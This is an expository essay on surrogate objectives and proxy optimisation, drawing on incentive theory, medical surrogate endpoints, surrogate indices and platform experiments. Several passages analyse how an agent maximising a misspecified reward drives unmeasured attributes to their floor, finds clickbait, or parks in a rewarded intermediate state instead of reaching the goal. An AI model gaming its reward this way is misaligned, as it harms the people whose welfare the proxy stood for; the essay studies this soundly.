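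Holmstrom and Milgrom think this helps explain why so few employment contracts contain strong incentives. They cite fast-food chains, where franchisees kept at least 90% of sales while managers of very similar company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus. A manager's care for the restaurant's long-term value is hard to measure, whereas a franchisee owns that value and needs no bonus to protect it. They also cite Anderson and Schmittlein, who found that among electronics firms, difficulty in measuring individual sales was the best predictor that a firm would employ its own sales staff instead of using independent representatives. Both patterns fit the theory, but the firms compared may also differ in other ways.

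### Software has no effort costs

It is natural to object that the model depends on a teacher who gets tired and worries about money. Software does neither.

Risk aversion matters little, because it appears only in the denominator of the formula and the table shows the bonus falling to zero even without it. Effort costs matter mainly through C₁₂, which measures whether doing more of one task makes the other harder. The same trade-off arises in software that allocates caseworkers' hours, hospital beds or screen space, because an hour spent on one client is not available for another.

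The problem is worse with a software agent than with a teacher. Halving a teacher's bonus gives more influence to the teacher's own interest in the subject. A maximising agent has no separate interest in thinking skills, and halving all its rewards leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. To get the effect of a smaller bonus, the designer has to add another term to be weighed against the surrogate, such as a penalty for departing from current practice.

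Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, also contrast employees, who come with their own goals, with AI systems, which get their goals from the designer. Once a system is running on a reward that differs from what the designer wants, each side does well by its own standard at the other's expense, even though the relationship looks cooperative because the designer supplied the goal.

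### Why the omitted attributes fall to their minimum

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* presents a model with scarcity but no effort costs or risk aversion. A state of the world is a list of L attributes, s = (s₁, …, s_L), and welfare u(s) is continuous and strictly increasing in each. A state is feasible if c(s) ≤ 0, where c is also continuous and strictly increasing, so more of any attribute uses more resources. Each attribute has a minimum value. The surrogate r is continuous and strictly increasing in J of the attributes, with J < L, and does not depend on the others. The agent moves the world through feasible states until the surrogate approaches its highest feasible value.

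By Theorem 1, if the world settles at some state, every omitted attribute is at its floor there. The proof is by contradiction. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the agent could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute in the surrogate. This would raise the surrogate, so the world would not have settled there.

Whether this is a disaster depends on how bad the floor is. Theorem 2 concerns the worst case. It requires that, for every level of welfare v, the states that satisfy c(s) ≤ 0 and have welfare of at least v form a compact set, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction either exhausts the resources or pushes welfare below v. One sufficient condition in the paper includes a form of diminishing returns, in which the welfare an attribute yields per unit of resources falls towards zero as the attribute grows.

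By the theorem, this condition holds if and only if omitting an attribute can make welfare arbitrarily low. More exactly, for every welfare level v, every surrogate of the kind described and every omitted attribute, there is a floor low enough that maximising the surrogate eventually brings welfare down to v or less.

When the set of feasible states with welfare of at least v is compact, the surrogate has a highest value within it. If the floor is low enough, the agent can start from the state with that value and lower the omitted attribute a little further to raise one that the surrogate includes. This makes the surrogate higher than in any state with welfare of at least v, so its maximum must lie among the states with lower welfare. For the converse, the proof assumes that the set is not compact and constructs a surrogate that an agent can maximise while welfare keeps returning to v or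 above.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two attributes, x and y. Welfare is x + y, the surrogate is x alone, and a state is feasible if 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Welfare peaks at 6.64, when x = y ≈ 3.32. If y has a floor of 0, an agent that maximises x ends at x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, with welfare of 4.25. If the floor is −10 instead, the agent gives up 10 more units of y to gain 0.07 of x, and welfare falls to about −5.7.

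The example also shows that the designer's loss is limited if y cannot fall far. A failure of compactness may also help. In another of Neth's examples, the resource limit is x + y ≤ 5, welfare is x + 2y and the surrogate is y. Each unit of x that the agent gives up allows one more unit of y, which always adds twice as much to welfare, so trading x for y never makes welfare worse.

The most useful assumption to drop is that the agent is allowed to use up the omitted attributes. If the agent must leave them at their present levels, the designer can set the surrogate equal to welfare with those levels filled in. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* shows that the surrogate then equals welfare in every state the agent can reach. This constraint is hard to enforce because it requires protecting many attributes that the designer may not be able to measure or even name.

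### When the result is worse than doing nothing

Neth doubts that compactness is the right condition. It implies only that omission would be terrible if some floor were low enough, and real floors may not be that low. It also excludes any welfare function with a lower limit. In the example above, compactness fails if x + y is replaced with an S-shaped function of x + y that stays between 0 and 1, even though the ranking of states is unchanged and an agent that maximises x still ends in the wrong state.

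He proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance requires every feasible state with the highest welfare to have at least one omitted attribute above its floor. By Theorem 1, every omitted attribute is at its floor at the surrogate's maximum, so welfare is not maximised there and regret is positive. Actual Balance is stronger, requiring that some omitted attribute be above its floor today and that every feasible state with that attribute at its floor be worse than today's state. Maximising the surrogate then leaves people worse off than if the designer had done nothing.

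The two losses can differ greatly. In the example with a floor of 0, regret is 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.4, wherever the agent starts. Maximising x lowers welfare by 1.75 from a starting point of (3, 3), where welfare is 6, but raises it by 0.25 from (2, 2), where welfare is 4. A designer who compared the result only with the starting point would be pleased in the second case, although the agent missed most of the possible improvement.

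Actual Balance seems the more useful condition because a designer can often judge it without measuring the omitted attribute. A head teacher may be unable to measure curiosity but can still judge whether a school with no curiosity and the best test scores its budget could buy would be worse than the present one. If it would be, an agent that maximises test scores without limit will do harm, provided the model's other assumptions hold. However, the condition does not show when the harm starts, because the theorems describe only the end state of the process.

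### Hospitals that choose their patients

Sometimes a surrogate omits whole groups of people. *Operationalizing Counterfactual Metrics* (Wang, Bates and colleagues, 2023) studies quality measures that average outcomes over only the patients a hospital treats. New York's health department published one such measure, hospitals' surgical death rates. Wang and colleagues start from a study of this policy by Dranove and colleagues (2003). According to that study, publishing the rates led to much worse outcomes for severely ill patients, because hospitals had a reason to treat the healthiest patients instead of those who would benefit most.

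Take three hypothetical patients, with these chances of survival:

| Patient | With surgery | Without surgery | Benefit of surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 98% | 99% | −1 point |
| Bob | 90% | 70% | +20 points |
| Cat | 60% | 20% | +40 points |

Suppose a hospital is choosing which of three patients, Ann, Bob and Cat, to operate on, and it wants the highest average survival among those who have surgery. It operates only on Ann because she has the best chance of surviving with surgery, even though she is the only one whom surgery would harm. The measure omits what would have happened to Ann without surgery, and it omits Bob and Cat because they don't have surgery.

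Regret can be arbitrarily large under this measure, because the measure does not limit how well the treated patients would have done without treatment, or how much the others lose by going without it. Wang and colleagues prove this on the assumption that untreated outcomes are unbounded. In the example, survival rates lie between 0 and 1, so the loss cannot exceed one life per patient.

The repair takes two changes. First, the regulator subtracts an estimate of how each treated patient would have done untreated. The hospital then gains nothing by operating on Ann, but it still maximises an average, so it operates only on Cat and scores 40. Adding Bob would lower the average to 30. Second, the regulator rewards the total benefit instead of the average. Operating on both Bob and Cat now scores 60, the most surgery can achieve here. Regret is zero if the estimates are unbiased and the hospital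 knows no more about its patients than the regulator does.

Wang and colleagues calculated how reward-maximising hospitals would behave on two sets of clinical records. The first contains 300 cases of colic in horses, some treated with surgery. The researchers fitted a statistical model of each horse's chance of survival with and without surgery, treated its predictions as the truth, and scored survival as 1 and death as −1. When rewarded for average outcome, the hospital operated on 19% of the horses, for an average gain of zero. When rewarded for average benefit, it operated on 0.4%, for a gain of 0.008. When rewarded for total benefit, it operated on 24%, for a gain of 0.148. The second set covers 7,264 stroke patients who received either aspirin alone or aspirin with heparin. The gains there were 0.00004 for average outcome, 0.00013 for average benefit and 0.025 for total benefit.

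These figures describe simulated hospitals with perfect knowledge of a fitted model. They show how strongly each measure rewards choosing the wrong patients. Evidence on what real hospitals do has to come from studies like that of Dranove and colleagues.

The repair works less well when doctors know more than the regulator. Suppose two patients look identical in the regulator's files, with an estimated 50% chance of surviving without surgery. The doctor can see that one is robust (80% without surgery, 75% with it) and the other frail (20% without, 45% with). Operating on the robust patient earns the hospital 25 points and harms the patient. The hospital would lose 5 points by operating on the frail one, even though surgery more than doubles that patient's chance of survival.

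Wang and colleagues prove that regret per patient is at most 2γ, where γ is the average gap between the regulator's estimate of the untreated outcome and the doctor's. More data does not always help. In the stroke records, a regulator who subtracted the same average from every patient's outcome turned the gain of 0.025 into a loss of 0.049. Accounting for demographics increased the loss to 0.064.

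### Can engineering remove the limit?

These models make it possible to test Kasy's claim that engineering cannot remove the limits set by unmeasured outcomes. He argues that this is true even of inverse reinforcement learning, because it may correct the weights on the components that designers measure but cannot learn an unmeasured component.

The claim is right about information. Suppose the designer in Neth's example does not know whether welfare is x + y or just x, and no available data could settle it. The best state is (3.32, 3.32) if welfare is x + y and (4.25, 0) if it is just x, and no single policy reaches both. The best compromise is about (3.88, 2.40), which loses 0.37 in either case, and no algorithm can guarantee a smaller loss.

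But 0.37 is much less than the 2.4 that the designer risks by maximising x alone, so much of the possible loss depends on the design. To find the compromise, the designer needs to know roughly how x trades off against y, but does not need to keep measuring y. Similarly, in the hospital case, nobody observes how a treated patient would have done untreated, but a regulator can estimate it from clinical trials, and the remaining loss depends on how good the estimate is.

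A designer can also protect what nobody measures by restricting what the agent may do. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe employers who limit their staff's outside activities most strictly where the main work is hardest to measure. They also find that employers should group tasks by ease of measurement, giving one worker the measurable tasks with strong incentives and another worker the rest. An employment agency could likewise let software schedule interviews and leave caseworkers to judge whether a job suits the person.

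Kasy might answer that this is his point, since he concludes that designers should often avoid deploying powerful algorithms that maximise measurable objectives. But if restricting the agent counts as engineering, his claim is too strong. No design can remove all of the loss, but the size of what remains varies greatly between cases, and the argument from observability alone doesn't show that it is large.

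Another reply to Kasy is that an omitted component may improve without being rewarded. If it is a complement of the measured one, rewarding the measured one helps both. This is why the best bonus in the table for the teacher is higher at k = −0.5 than at k = 0. The employment agency's employed share worked similarly, since it ignored the quality of matches but good matches also lasted longer. In the model with L attributes, this possibility conflicts with the assumption that more of every attribute uses more resources. For the reply to hold, the tasks must also remain complements at the effort levels the agent chooses. A teacher can teach reasoning through arithmetic for a while, but once the timetable is full, more drill leaves less time for discussion.

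Designers can also measure a missing component later and add it to the reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare rewards with contracts, which are almost always incomplete. A contract to deliver peas next Tuesday may not mention hurricanes or rotten peas. Some gaps arise because people cannot think of everything, or because nobody could verify the missing term. Others are deliberate, because the parties expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate, just as a designer can plan to revise a reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield still call misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and want AI systems to learn to fill gaps as people do with contracts, by drawing on the law and social norms.

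Even a poor measure of the missing component can help a great deal. For the teacher with k = 0.9 and an exact test of basic skills, the best bonus was 0.10. Suppose the school also finds a noisy measure of thinking skills, with ρσ² = 1. The general formula in Holmstrom and Milgrom then gives a bonus of 0.50 for thinking skills and 0.55 for basic skills. The school can reward basic skills more than five times as strongly as before because teachers now have a reason to keep teaching thinking skills.

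*Consequences of Misaligned AI* also analyses a designer who keeps revising the surrogate. At each revision, the designer should include the attributes that currently yield the most welfare per unit of resources. In Neth's example, a unit of resources at the point (2, 4) produces four times as much x as y. Rewarding x is therefore right for now, and welfare rises from 6 to 6.64 as the agent moves to (3.32, 3.32), where the designer must stop it. The paper guarantees improvement if the agent never wastes resources and changes the world slowly relative to how often the designer revises the surrogate.

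Neth objects that this assumes away the original problem. To know which attribute to reward next, the designer must be able to measure every attribute and know how much each contributes to welfare, and a designer who could do that would hardly need a surrogate. This objection defeats the guarantee, but it is weaker against the practice. In the example, the designer only has to notice that y has become scarcer than x, and a rough survey might be enough for that. A survey would not help, however, if the damage appeared only years after the agent acted.

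## Short-term surrogates for long-term welfare

A school authority deciding on class sizes may care most about what its pupils will earn as adults. It could measure those earnings in twenty years, but it has to set class sizes now, using little more than test scores. Whether an outcome takes too long to observe depends on how often the decision has to be made. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (Yang, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a firm that runs one marketing campaign a year. The firm will know its revenue for the coming year before it plans the next campaign, but not its revenue for the coming three years.

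The firm could leave its campaigns unchanged until the three years are up, but it would learn nothing in the meantime. It could also maximise early revenue and hope that later revenue follows. A more careful firm would learn from earlier customers which early signs reliably indicate later revenue, as the employment agency can from its old placements. Statisticians and economists have studied when inferring later outcomes from early signs is sound.

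### Prentice's condition

In medicine, a surrogate endpoint is an early measure that stands in for the outcome doctors care about, as tumour size does for survival. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, wanted to reserve the word "surrogate" for measures that meet a criterion he called rather restrictive. The criterion is that a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether the treatment has any relation to the true endpoint.

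Later work turns this into a condition on probabilities. Let a be the treatment, x a person's background before treatment, m the short-term measures, and u the long-term outcome, which is welfare here. The surrogacy condition is

P(u | m, x, a) = P(u | m, x).

The condition means that once we know m and x, knowing the treatment does not help us predict u. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure but also damages the liver. Among patients with the same blood pressure, those on the drug will die sooner, so blood pressure fails the condition. When the condition holds, m and x together work like the state in a Markov decision problem.

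Bibaut, Kallus and Lal (2024), in *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*, point out that the condition contains two requirements. The first is full mediation, meaning the treatment affects the long-term outcome only through the short-term measures. The liver damage violates this requirement. The second is that no unobserved factor influences both the short-term measures and the long-term outcome. Randomising the treatment does not rule out such a factor, because the experimenter randomises the drug but not the blood pressure.

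### The surrogate index

A single measure rarely meets the condition. Test scores, for instance, miss social skills that also affect earnings. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, which first circulated in 2019, combine several short-term measures into one prediction of the long-term outcome:

r(m, x) = E_old[u | m, x].

This surrogate index is the average long-term outcome, in historical records, of people with early measures m and background x. The historical records must contain m, x and u, but they need not include the treatment. The new experiment must contain a, m and x, but it need not wait for u. The estimate then takes three steps:

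1. Fit a model to the historical records that predicts u from m and x, for example by regression.
2. Use the model to predict u for each person in the experiment.
3. Subtract the average prediction in the control group from the average prediction in the treatment group.

If the model is linear, this means multiplying the treatment's effect on each measure by that measure's weight in the regression and adding the results. Suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. Suppose also that, in older records, each extra point in maths goes with a graduation rate 0.5 percentage points higher, and each extra point in reading with a rate 1 percentage point higher. The estimated effect on graduation is then 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 4 percentage points.

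This estimate is correct only if three assumptions hold. First, no hidden difference between the treated and untreated people explains their outcomes, which randomisation ensures. Second, the surrogacy condition holds in the experiment. Third, the early measures predict the long-term outcome in the same way in the experiment as in the historical records. Athey and colleagues call this comparability and note that earlier work relied on it without stating it. Researchers cannot test these assumptions with the two datasets alone, because neither records both the treatment and the long-term outcome for the same people.

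Comparability can fail in advertising. If the historical records come from informative advertisements, people who clicked were often interested in the product, so clicks predict purchases. A clickbait advertisement attracts clicks from people with no interest in buying, so an index based on clicks overrates it. Athey and colleagues suggest adding the time people spend on the seller's website, which would probably reduce the error, since people who clicked by mistake soon leave.

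They also derive formulas for the errors. Suppose surrogacy holds but comparability does not, and leave out background variables for simplicity. The true effect minus the estimated effect is then

Σₘ [p₁(m) − p₀(m)] · [E_new(u | m) − E_old(u | m)],

where p₁(m) and p₀(m) are the shares of treated and untreated people with measures m. The first bracket is the treatment's effect on the measures, and the second is the change in what the measures predict. A treatment that hardly moves the measures therefore cannot cause a large error of this kind. But an agent that maximises the index looks for treatments that move the measures a lot, and for those treatments even a modest change in the relation can matter.

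### A test on job seekers

Athey and colleagues tried the index on GAIN, a 1980s Californian programme that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside, staff encouraged people to take any job they could find, much like the employment agency's fast policy. The evaluators had randomly assigned 4,405 people there to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, and researchers had data on them for 36 quarters. Over those nine years, the programme raised the employment rate by an average of 6.4 percentage points. The effect was large at first and later declined.

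For the test, Athey and colleagues set aside the long-term outcomes from Riverside. They built the index from 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, where the programme put more weight on training. They compared it with a naive estimate, which assumes the average effect so far will continue.

| Quarters observed | Naive estimate (percentage points) | Surrogate index (percentage points) |
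|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| True nine-year effect | 6.4 | 6.4 |

After six quarters, the naive estimate was nearly twice the true effect, while the index was almost exactly right. Estimating the nine-year average is a little easier because those six quarters make up a sixth of it.

Because the long-term outcomes were available, Athey and colleagues could also test the assumptions. With one quarter of data, surrogacy clearly failed, because people in the programme later had an employment rate 5.2 points higher than control-group members with the same early record. With six quarters, the remaining difference was 0.4 points, which could easily be chance. Comparability failed even with six quarters. People in Riverside did about 1.1 points worse than people elsewhere with similar records, a small gap but too large to be chance. The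 estimate may have stayed accurate because subtracting the control group's average cancels any gap that is the same for everyone.

An analyst working in 1990 could not have known that one quarter was far too few and six were enough. Athey and colleagues therefore propose a public library of indices that have matched long-term results in earlier studies, so that someone evaluating a new job-training programme could start with measures that worked for similar programmes.

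### The surrogate paradox

A treatment can raise a surrogate that is correlated with better outcomes and still make outcomes worse. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, a streaming service considers a home page change that affects heavy and occasional users differently.

| Users | Share of users | Monthly hours before | Retention before | Effect on hours | Effect on retention |
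|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 80% | 20 | 95% | +5 | 0 |
| Occasional | 20% | 5 | 60% | −1 | −10 points |
| All | 100% | 17 | 88% | +3.8 | −2 points |

In the service's past data, heavy users watch 15 hours more than occasional users, and their retention is 35 points higher, or about 2.3 points per hour. An index with that slope predicts that 3.8 extra hours will raise retention by nearly 9 points, but retention actually falls by 2 points.

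Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments*, describe such a case and stress that it can arise even with full mediation. In the example, occasional users may leave precisely because they watch less, so the whole effect passes through hours of use. The problem comes from an unobserved factor, such as free time, that makes people both watch more and keep their subscriptions.

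This breaks the surrogacy condition. Suppose that hours vary a good deal within each group, and that two people each watch 12 hours, one with the new home page and one without. The person with the new page is more likely to be an occasional user, because the change has pushed many heavy users who would have watched 12 hours up to 17. So even among people with the same hours, knowing who has the new page helps predict who will leave.

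### Drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats

The best-known medical case is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. People who have many irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors had been prescribing drugs that suppress these beats, hoping to prevent deaths. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt et al., 1991) reported the trial's results for two of these drugs.

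Before randomising each patient, the investigators checked that a drug suppressed that patient's irregular beats, so treatment had already succeeded on the surrogate for everyone in the comparison. They then gave 755 patients their drug and 743 a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 on placebo (3.5%). Arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients in the drug group and 16 in the placebo group.

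Both requirements of the surrogacy condition probably failed. Damage to the heart muscle can cause both irregular beats and sudden death, so removing the beats need not remove the danger. The drugs also seem to have triggered fatal arrhythmias, an effect that the count of irregular beats did not measure. If the trial had measured only heart rhythm, its results would have supported using both drugs.

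### Discounts for newspaper subscribers

The irregular-beat count gave the wrong direction for the effect on survival. An error in size alone may do no harm, because someone choosing between two actions needs to know only which is better. Yang and colleagues prove this for policies that choose a treatment for each person. Let τ(x) be the true long-term gain from treating people with background x, and p(x) their share of the population. If the only choice is whether to treat, then

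Regret = Σ p(x) |τ(x)|, summed over the x for which the index gets the sign of τ(x) wrong.

An index that halved every effect would have zero regret. When an effect is near zero, a small error can flip its estimated sign, but the loss from that mistake is also small.

Yang and colleagues then ran experiments at *The Boston Globe*, which wanted to know which digital subscribers to offer a discount. Welfare here means the newspaper's long-term revenue. In August 2018, the newspaper selected 806 subscribers from a sample of about 45,000 and cut their price from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks. It chose them at random, but gave those who seemed likely to cancel a higher chance of a discount.

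Discounts are a hard case for short-run surrogates because their cost comes before their benefit. A discount for a subscriber who would have stayed anyway costs the newspaper about $15.50 in revenue over the eight weeks, while a subscriber whom the discount persuades to stay may keep paying for years. Yang and colleagues used two kinds of short-term measure, the revenue from each subscriber over the first six months and the number of articles the subscriber read in each of 20 sections of the website. They estimated from earlier subscribers how these measures predicted later revenue, and used the resulting index to work out who should get a discount.

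Eighteen months after the experiment began, they could compare policies by true revenue:

- Policies based on the surrogate index did better than giving nobody a discount, as long as the index used at least two months of data. With one month, the discount had not yet ended, and nobody had reacted to the price going back up.
- Policies that maximised short-run revenue, over any period from one month to six, did not detectably beat giving nobody a discount.
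- The policy fitted to true 18-month revenue earned an estimated $8 more per subscriber than the one based on the six-month index, with a 95% interval from $5 less to $24 more. The two policies made the same choice for 72% of subscribers.

The evidence that the index did better than nothing is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did as well as the true outcome. With only 806 discounts, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate loss. Yang and colleagues also estimate that their approach was worth $4–5 million over three years across this experiment and a second one, but they based that figure on revenue the index predicted.

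### What online platforms report

Online platforms constantly face the same delay, because they run thousands of experiments a year and most last only weeks. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. The long-term outcomes it discusses are mainly commercial, such as how many people still use a service after six months, which does not show whether heavy use is good for them.

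The workshop participants largely agreed that an effect rarely changes sign between the short run and the long run. In 200 experiments at Netflix, for instance, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. The participants also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, which is the short-run effect on the metric that the platform cares about in the long run. The GAIN study is consistent with their view. Its naive estimate was far too large but had the right sign throughout, and the participants judged surrogates mostly by whether they led to the right decision.

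Reversals do occur, and several involve content quality. For a random group of users, Facebook turned off some of its quality rules, including those against clickbait. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When Facebook filtered out less relevant notifications, people spent less time on the service at first but more after a year.

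Although these exceptions are rare, they matter for an automated agent. Engineers propose most of the changes that platforms test, and few engineers deliberately promote clickbait. An agent that maximises clicks may find clickbait quickly, so a low rate of reversals in past experiments doesn't imply a low rate among the changes it would choose.

Sigerson and colleagues also warn that a surrogate index can make long-term effects look more certain than they are. Suppose the early measures explain a tenth of the variation in the long-term outcome. A confidence interval based on the predictions is then about a third as wide as one based on the outcomes, because the predictions vary much less. If the assumptions hold, that gain in precision is real, since the index removes variation unrelated to the treatment, but if they fail, the interval is just as narrow and is centered on the wrong value.

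In GAIN, with six quarters of data, the index had a standard error of 0.6 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for the estimate that used the true outcomes. Most of this apparent precision came from the surrogacy assumption. When Athey and colleagues dropped it, the same data were consistent with any effect between −18.6 and +12.4 points.

### Learning the index from past experiments

Workshop participants generally preferred to learn surrogates from past experiments rather than from ordinary records. Ordinary records mix the effect of watching more with differences between people who watch a lot and people who watch little. In a 21-month experiment on the number of advertisements on the music service Pandora, several standard methods for removing such differences still gave biased estimates, sometimes with the wrong sign.

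Experiments offer a way round this. Bibaut and colleagues consider an organisation that has run many experiments and knows both their short-term and their long-term results. Because each experiment assigned its treatment at random, the treated and untreated users had the same amount of free time on average. If the treatments that raised viewing also raised retention, free time cannot be the reason. The designer looks for a function h of the short-term measures whose average matches average long-term welfare under every past treatment:

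E[u | a] = E[h(m) | a], for every past treatment a.

The designer then uses h(m) in place of the old index when testing a new treatment.

This removes the bias from free time, but it assumes, roughly, that an extra hour has the same effect on retention whatever a user's unobserved characteristics. The assumption fails for the invented streaming service. Suppose that each hour gained or lost changes an occasional user's retention by 10 points and a heavy user's not at all, and that every past experiment added one hour for everybody. Retention then rose by 0.2 × 10 = 2 points each time. An index learned from these experiments predicts that the new home page, with its 3.8 extra hours, will raise retention by 7.6 points. This prediction is little better than the one from ordinary records and still has the wrong sign.

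The service could fix the problem by recording how much each person watched before the change. The experiments would then show an effect of 10 points per hour for occasional users and zero for heavy ones. The predicted effect of the new page would be 0.2 × (−1) × 10 = −2 points, which is correct. Another fix would be to include past experiments that, like the new page, affected the two groups differently. The workshop participants similarly agreed that an index generally works only for experiments of the kind it came from. An index from experiments on notifications, for example, may mislead when a platform changes how it ranks content.

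Chance also makes the estimated effects on viewing and retention rise and fall together across experiments, even if none of the treatments did anything. In a small experiment, the treatment group may happen to contain more keen users than the control group, which raises both its viewing and its retention. One remedy is to split each experiment's users at random into two halves and compare the effect on viewing in one half with the effect on retention in the other, because a chance imbalance in one half doesn't carry over to the other.

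A more basic problem is that most platforms have too few long experiments. To learn an index from experiments alone, they need at least one experiment for each measure in the index. The long experiments they do have are not typical, since teams usually stop an ordinary experiment early when the effect is very large. Sigerson and colleagues nonetheless conclude that even one or a few long experiments are valuable, because platforms can use them to detect a bad index even if they can't learn a good one from them.

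### When the policy keeps changing

A designer who uses the index to judge one change faces the problems above. Using it to guide a series of decisions adds another, because the historical records reflect whatever policy was in force when people lived through them. (Paying an agent its predicted future welfare as a reward in every period raises further difficulties, which come later.)

The employment agency can make this mistake even if it perfectly records who is unemployed and who has which kind of job. Suppose it has always used the fast policy and fits an index that predicts a person's total welfare over many years. Under that policy, an unemployed person enters a poor match after one period, so they are one period behind someone already in one. Average welfare per period is 2/3 of a unit, so the index is 2/3 of a unit higher for a poor match than for unemployment.

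Now the agency switches to the slow policy. A poor match lasts two periods on average and gives the worker 2 units of welfare before it ends. The worker starts looking for a good match only after that, while an unemployed person can start today. Under the slow policy a period is worth 5/2 on average, so the worker loses 5 units through the two-period delay, and a poor match is now 3 units worse than unemployment. If the agency next tests a scheme that puts unemployed people into stopgap jobs, the old index will show a gain of 2/3 per person when the true effect is a loss of 3. The early measures are as accurate as before, but their relationship to long-term welfare has changed because the agency now treats unemployed people differently.

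A new policy can also change which people show the behaviour being measured. Yang and colleagues suggest that some sections of a newspaper may attract only its most loyal readers, so that reading them predicts a long subscription. If the newspaper then gets casual readers to open those sections, reading them no longer predicts the same loyalty. One workshop participant described a cruder version, in which a platform finds that people active seven days after joining an experiment tend to be active after 60 days, and starts sending notifications every seven days. Activity on the seventh day goes up, but the platform has no reason to expect activity at 60 days to rise as well.

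*Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem* compares optimising a surrogate to a governor on a steam engine, which continually adjusts the supply of steam to match demand. On this view, optimisation stops being useful once further improvements in the surrogate no longer come with matching improvements in the target. A designer can check for this by continuing to randomise. In their second experiment, in July 2019, Yang and colleagues still partly randomised who received an offer, so that the results could guide the next policy. They found some evidence that subscribers' responses had changed since the first experiment, and fitted the next policy using only data from the second.

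Continued randomisation reveals a change in short-term responses within months, but detecting a change in how those responses predict the long-term outcome requires waiting for that outcome. If the outcome is three-year revenue and the firm revises its policy every year, the newest complete records come from customers who joined three years ago, under a policy the firm has since revised three times.

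## Rewarding progress as if it were the goal

A surrogate index predicts how much welfare will follow from someone's present situation, and a school authority can sensibly use one to choose between two class sizes. But suppose the authority pays each school every year in proportion to the predicted lifetime earnings of its current pupils. A school then makes the most money by enrolling as many promising pupils as it can and never letting them graduate, which keeps them from ever earning that income.

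The authority's mistake is to treat value as reward. The reward of a state is what being there is worth now, while its value also includes the rewards expected to follow. For chess, the lecture notes *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) assign a reward of 1 to a win, −1 to a loss and 0 to every other position. Capturing the opponent's queen therefore earns no reward, but the position afterwards has a high value because a win will probably follow.

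In the present notation, let u* be the highest average welfare per period that any policy achieves. The value of a state s is the expected total, under the best policy, of welfare above or below that average:

V(s) = E[(u(s₀) − u*) + (u(s₁) − u*) + (u(s₂) − u*) + … | s₀ = s].

If an agent makes a single decision and a competent person then takes over, the agent should choose the action that leads to the state with the highest value, so rewarding it for value does no harm. In a sequential problem, however, the agent receives the value V(s) in every period it spends in state s, although V(s) already counts what should happen after s. V(s) also depends on someone later taking the actions that make s promising, but an agent that can stay in s and keep receiving V(s) has no reason to take them.

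### An example with three states

Marklund and colleagues reduce the problem to a common state, an intermediate state and a goal. The agent can choose "move" or "stay" in each period:

- In the common state, "move" leads to the intermediate state with a small probability ε and otherwise has no effect.
- In the intermediate state, "move" always leads to the goal.
- From the goal, the agent returns to the common state whatever it does.

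"Stay" keeps the agent where it is in the common and intermediate states. Welfare per period is 0 in the common state, −1 in the intermediate state and M at the goal, where M is large. The problem resembles waiting for a place on an unpleasant training course that leads to a large one-off payment.

Let M = 20 and ε = 1/100. An agent that always moves spends 100 periods on average in the common state, then one in the intermediate state and one at the goal. Each cycle averages 102 periods and yields 20 − 1 = 19 units of welfare, or about 0.19 per period.

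Now suppose the surrogate equals welfare except in the intermediate state, where it is M/20 = 1 instead of −1. This seems like a modest reward for being one step from a goal worth 20.

| Policy | Welfare per period | Surrogate per period |
|---|---|---|
| Wait in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Go for the goal | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Stay in the intermediate state | −1 | 1 |

Staying in the intermediate state earns nearly five times as much surrogate reward as going for the goal. An agent that maximises the surrogate therefore moves until it reaches the intermediate state, then stays there permanently. Its average welfare is −1, which is the lowest any policy can produce and much worse than doing nothing.

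### How little value it takes

Marklund and colleagues say that a surrogate conflates reward and value to degree β if, apart from its scale and the addition of a constant, it equals

(1 − β) u(s) + β V(s),

with β greater than 0 and at most 1. In the example, the intermediate state's value is 18.6 above that of the common state, and the goal's is 19.8 above it. The two are close because the goal is only one step away. The surrogate in the table corresponds to a β of about 0.10, and any β above about 0.06 would make the agent stay.

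Their Theorem 1 generalises this. For any minimum degree of conflation β\* > 0, if M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that maximises a surrogate with at least that degree of conflation has an average welfare of −1. The proof requires ε < β\*/3 and M > 9/β\*², so for β\* = 0.1, M must be above 900. These bounds are conservative, since M = 20 was enough in the table.

The theorem fixes the mixture first and then makes the environment extreme enough for that mixture to fail. A slight mixture may therefore be harmless in a given environment, as a β of 0.05 would be with the numbers above. The paper draws its triangle of achievable policies for M = 20 and ε = 1/15. At that ε, the goal is within reach often enough that even the surrogate in the table, which gives a reward of 1 for the intermediate state, leads the agent to the goal. For M = 20, that surrogate fails only when ε is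 below 1/19.

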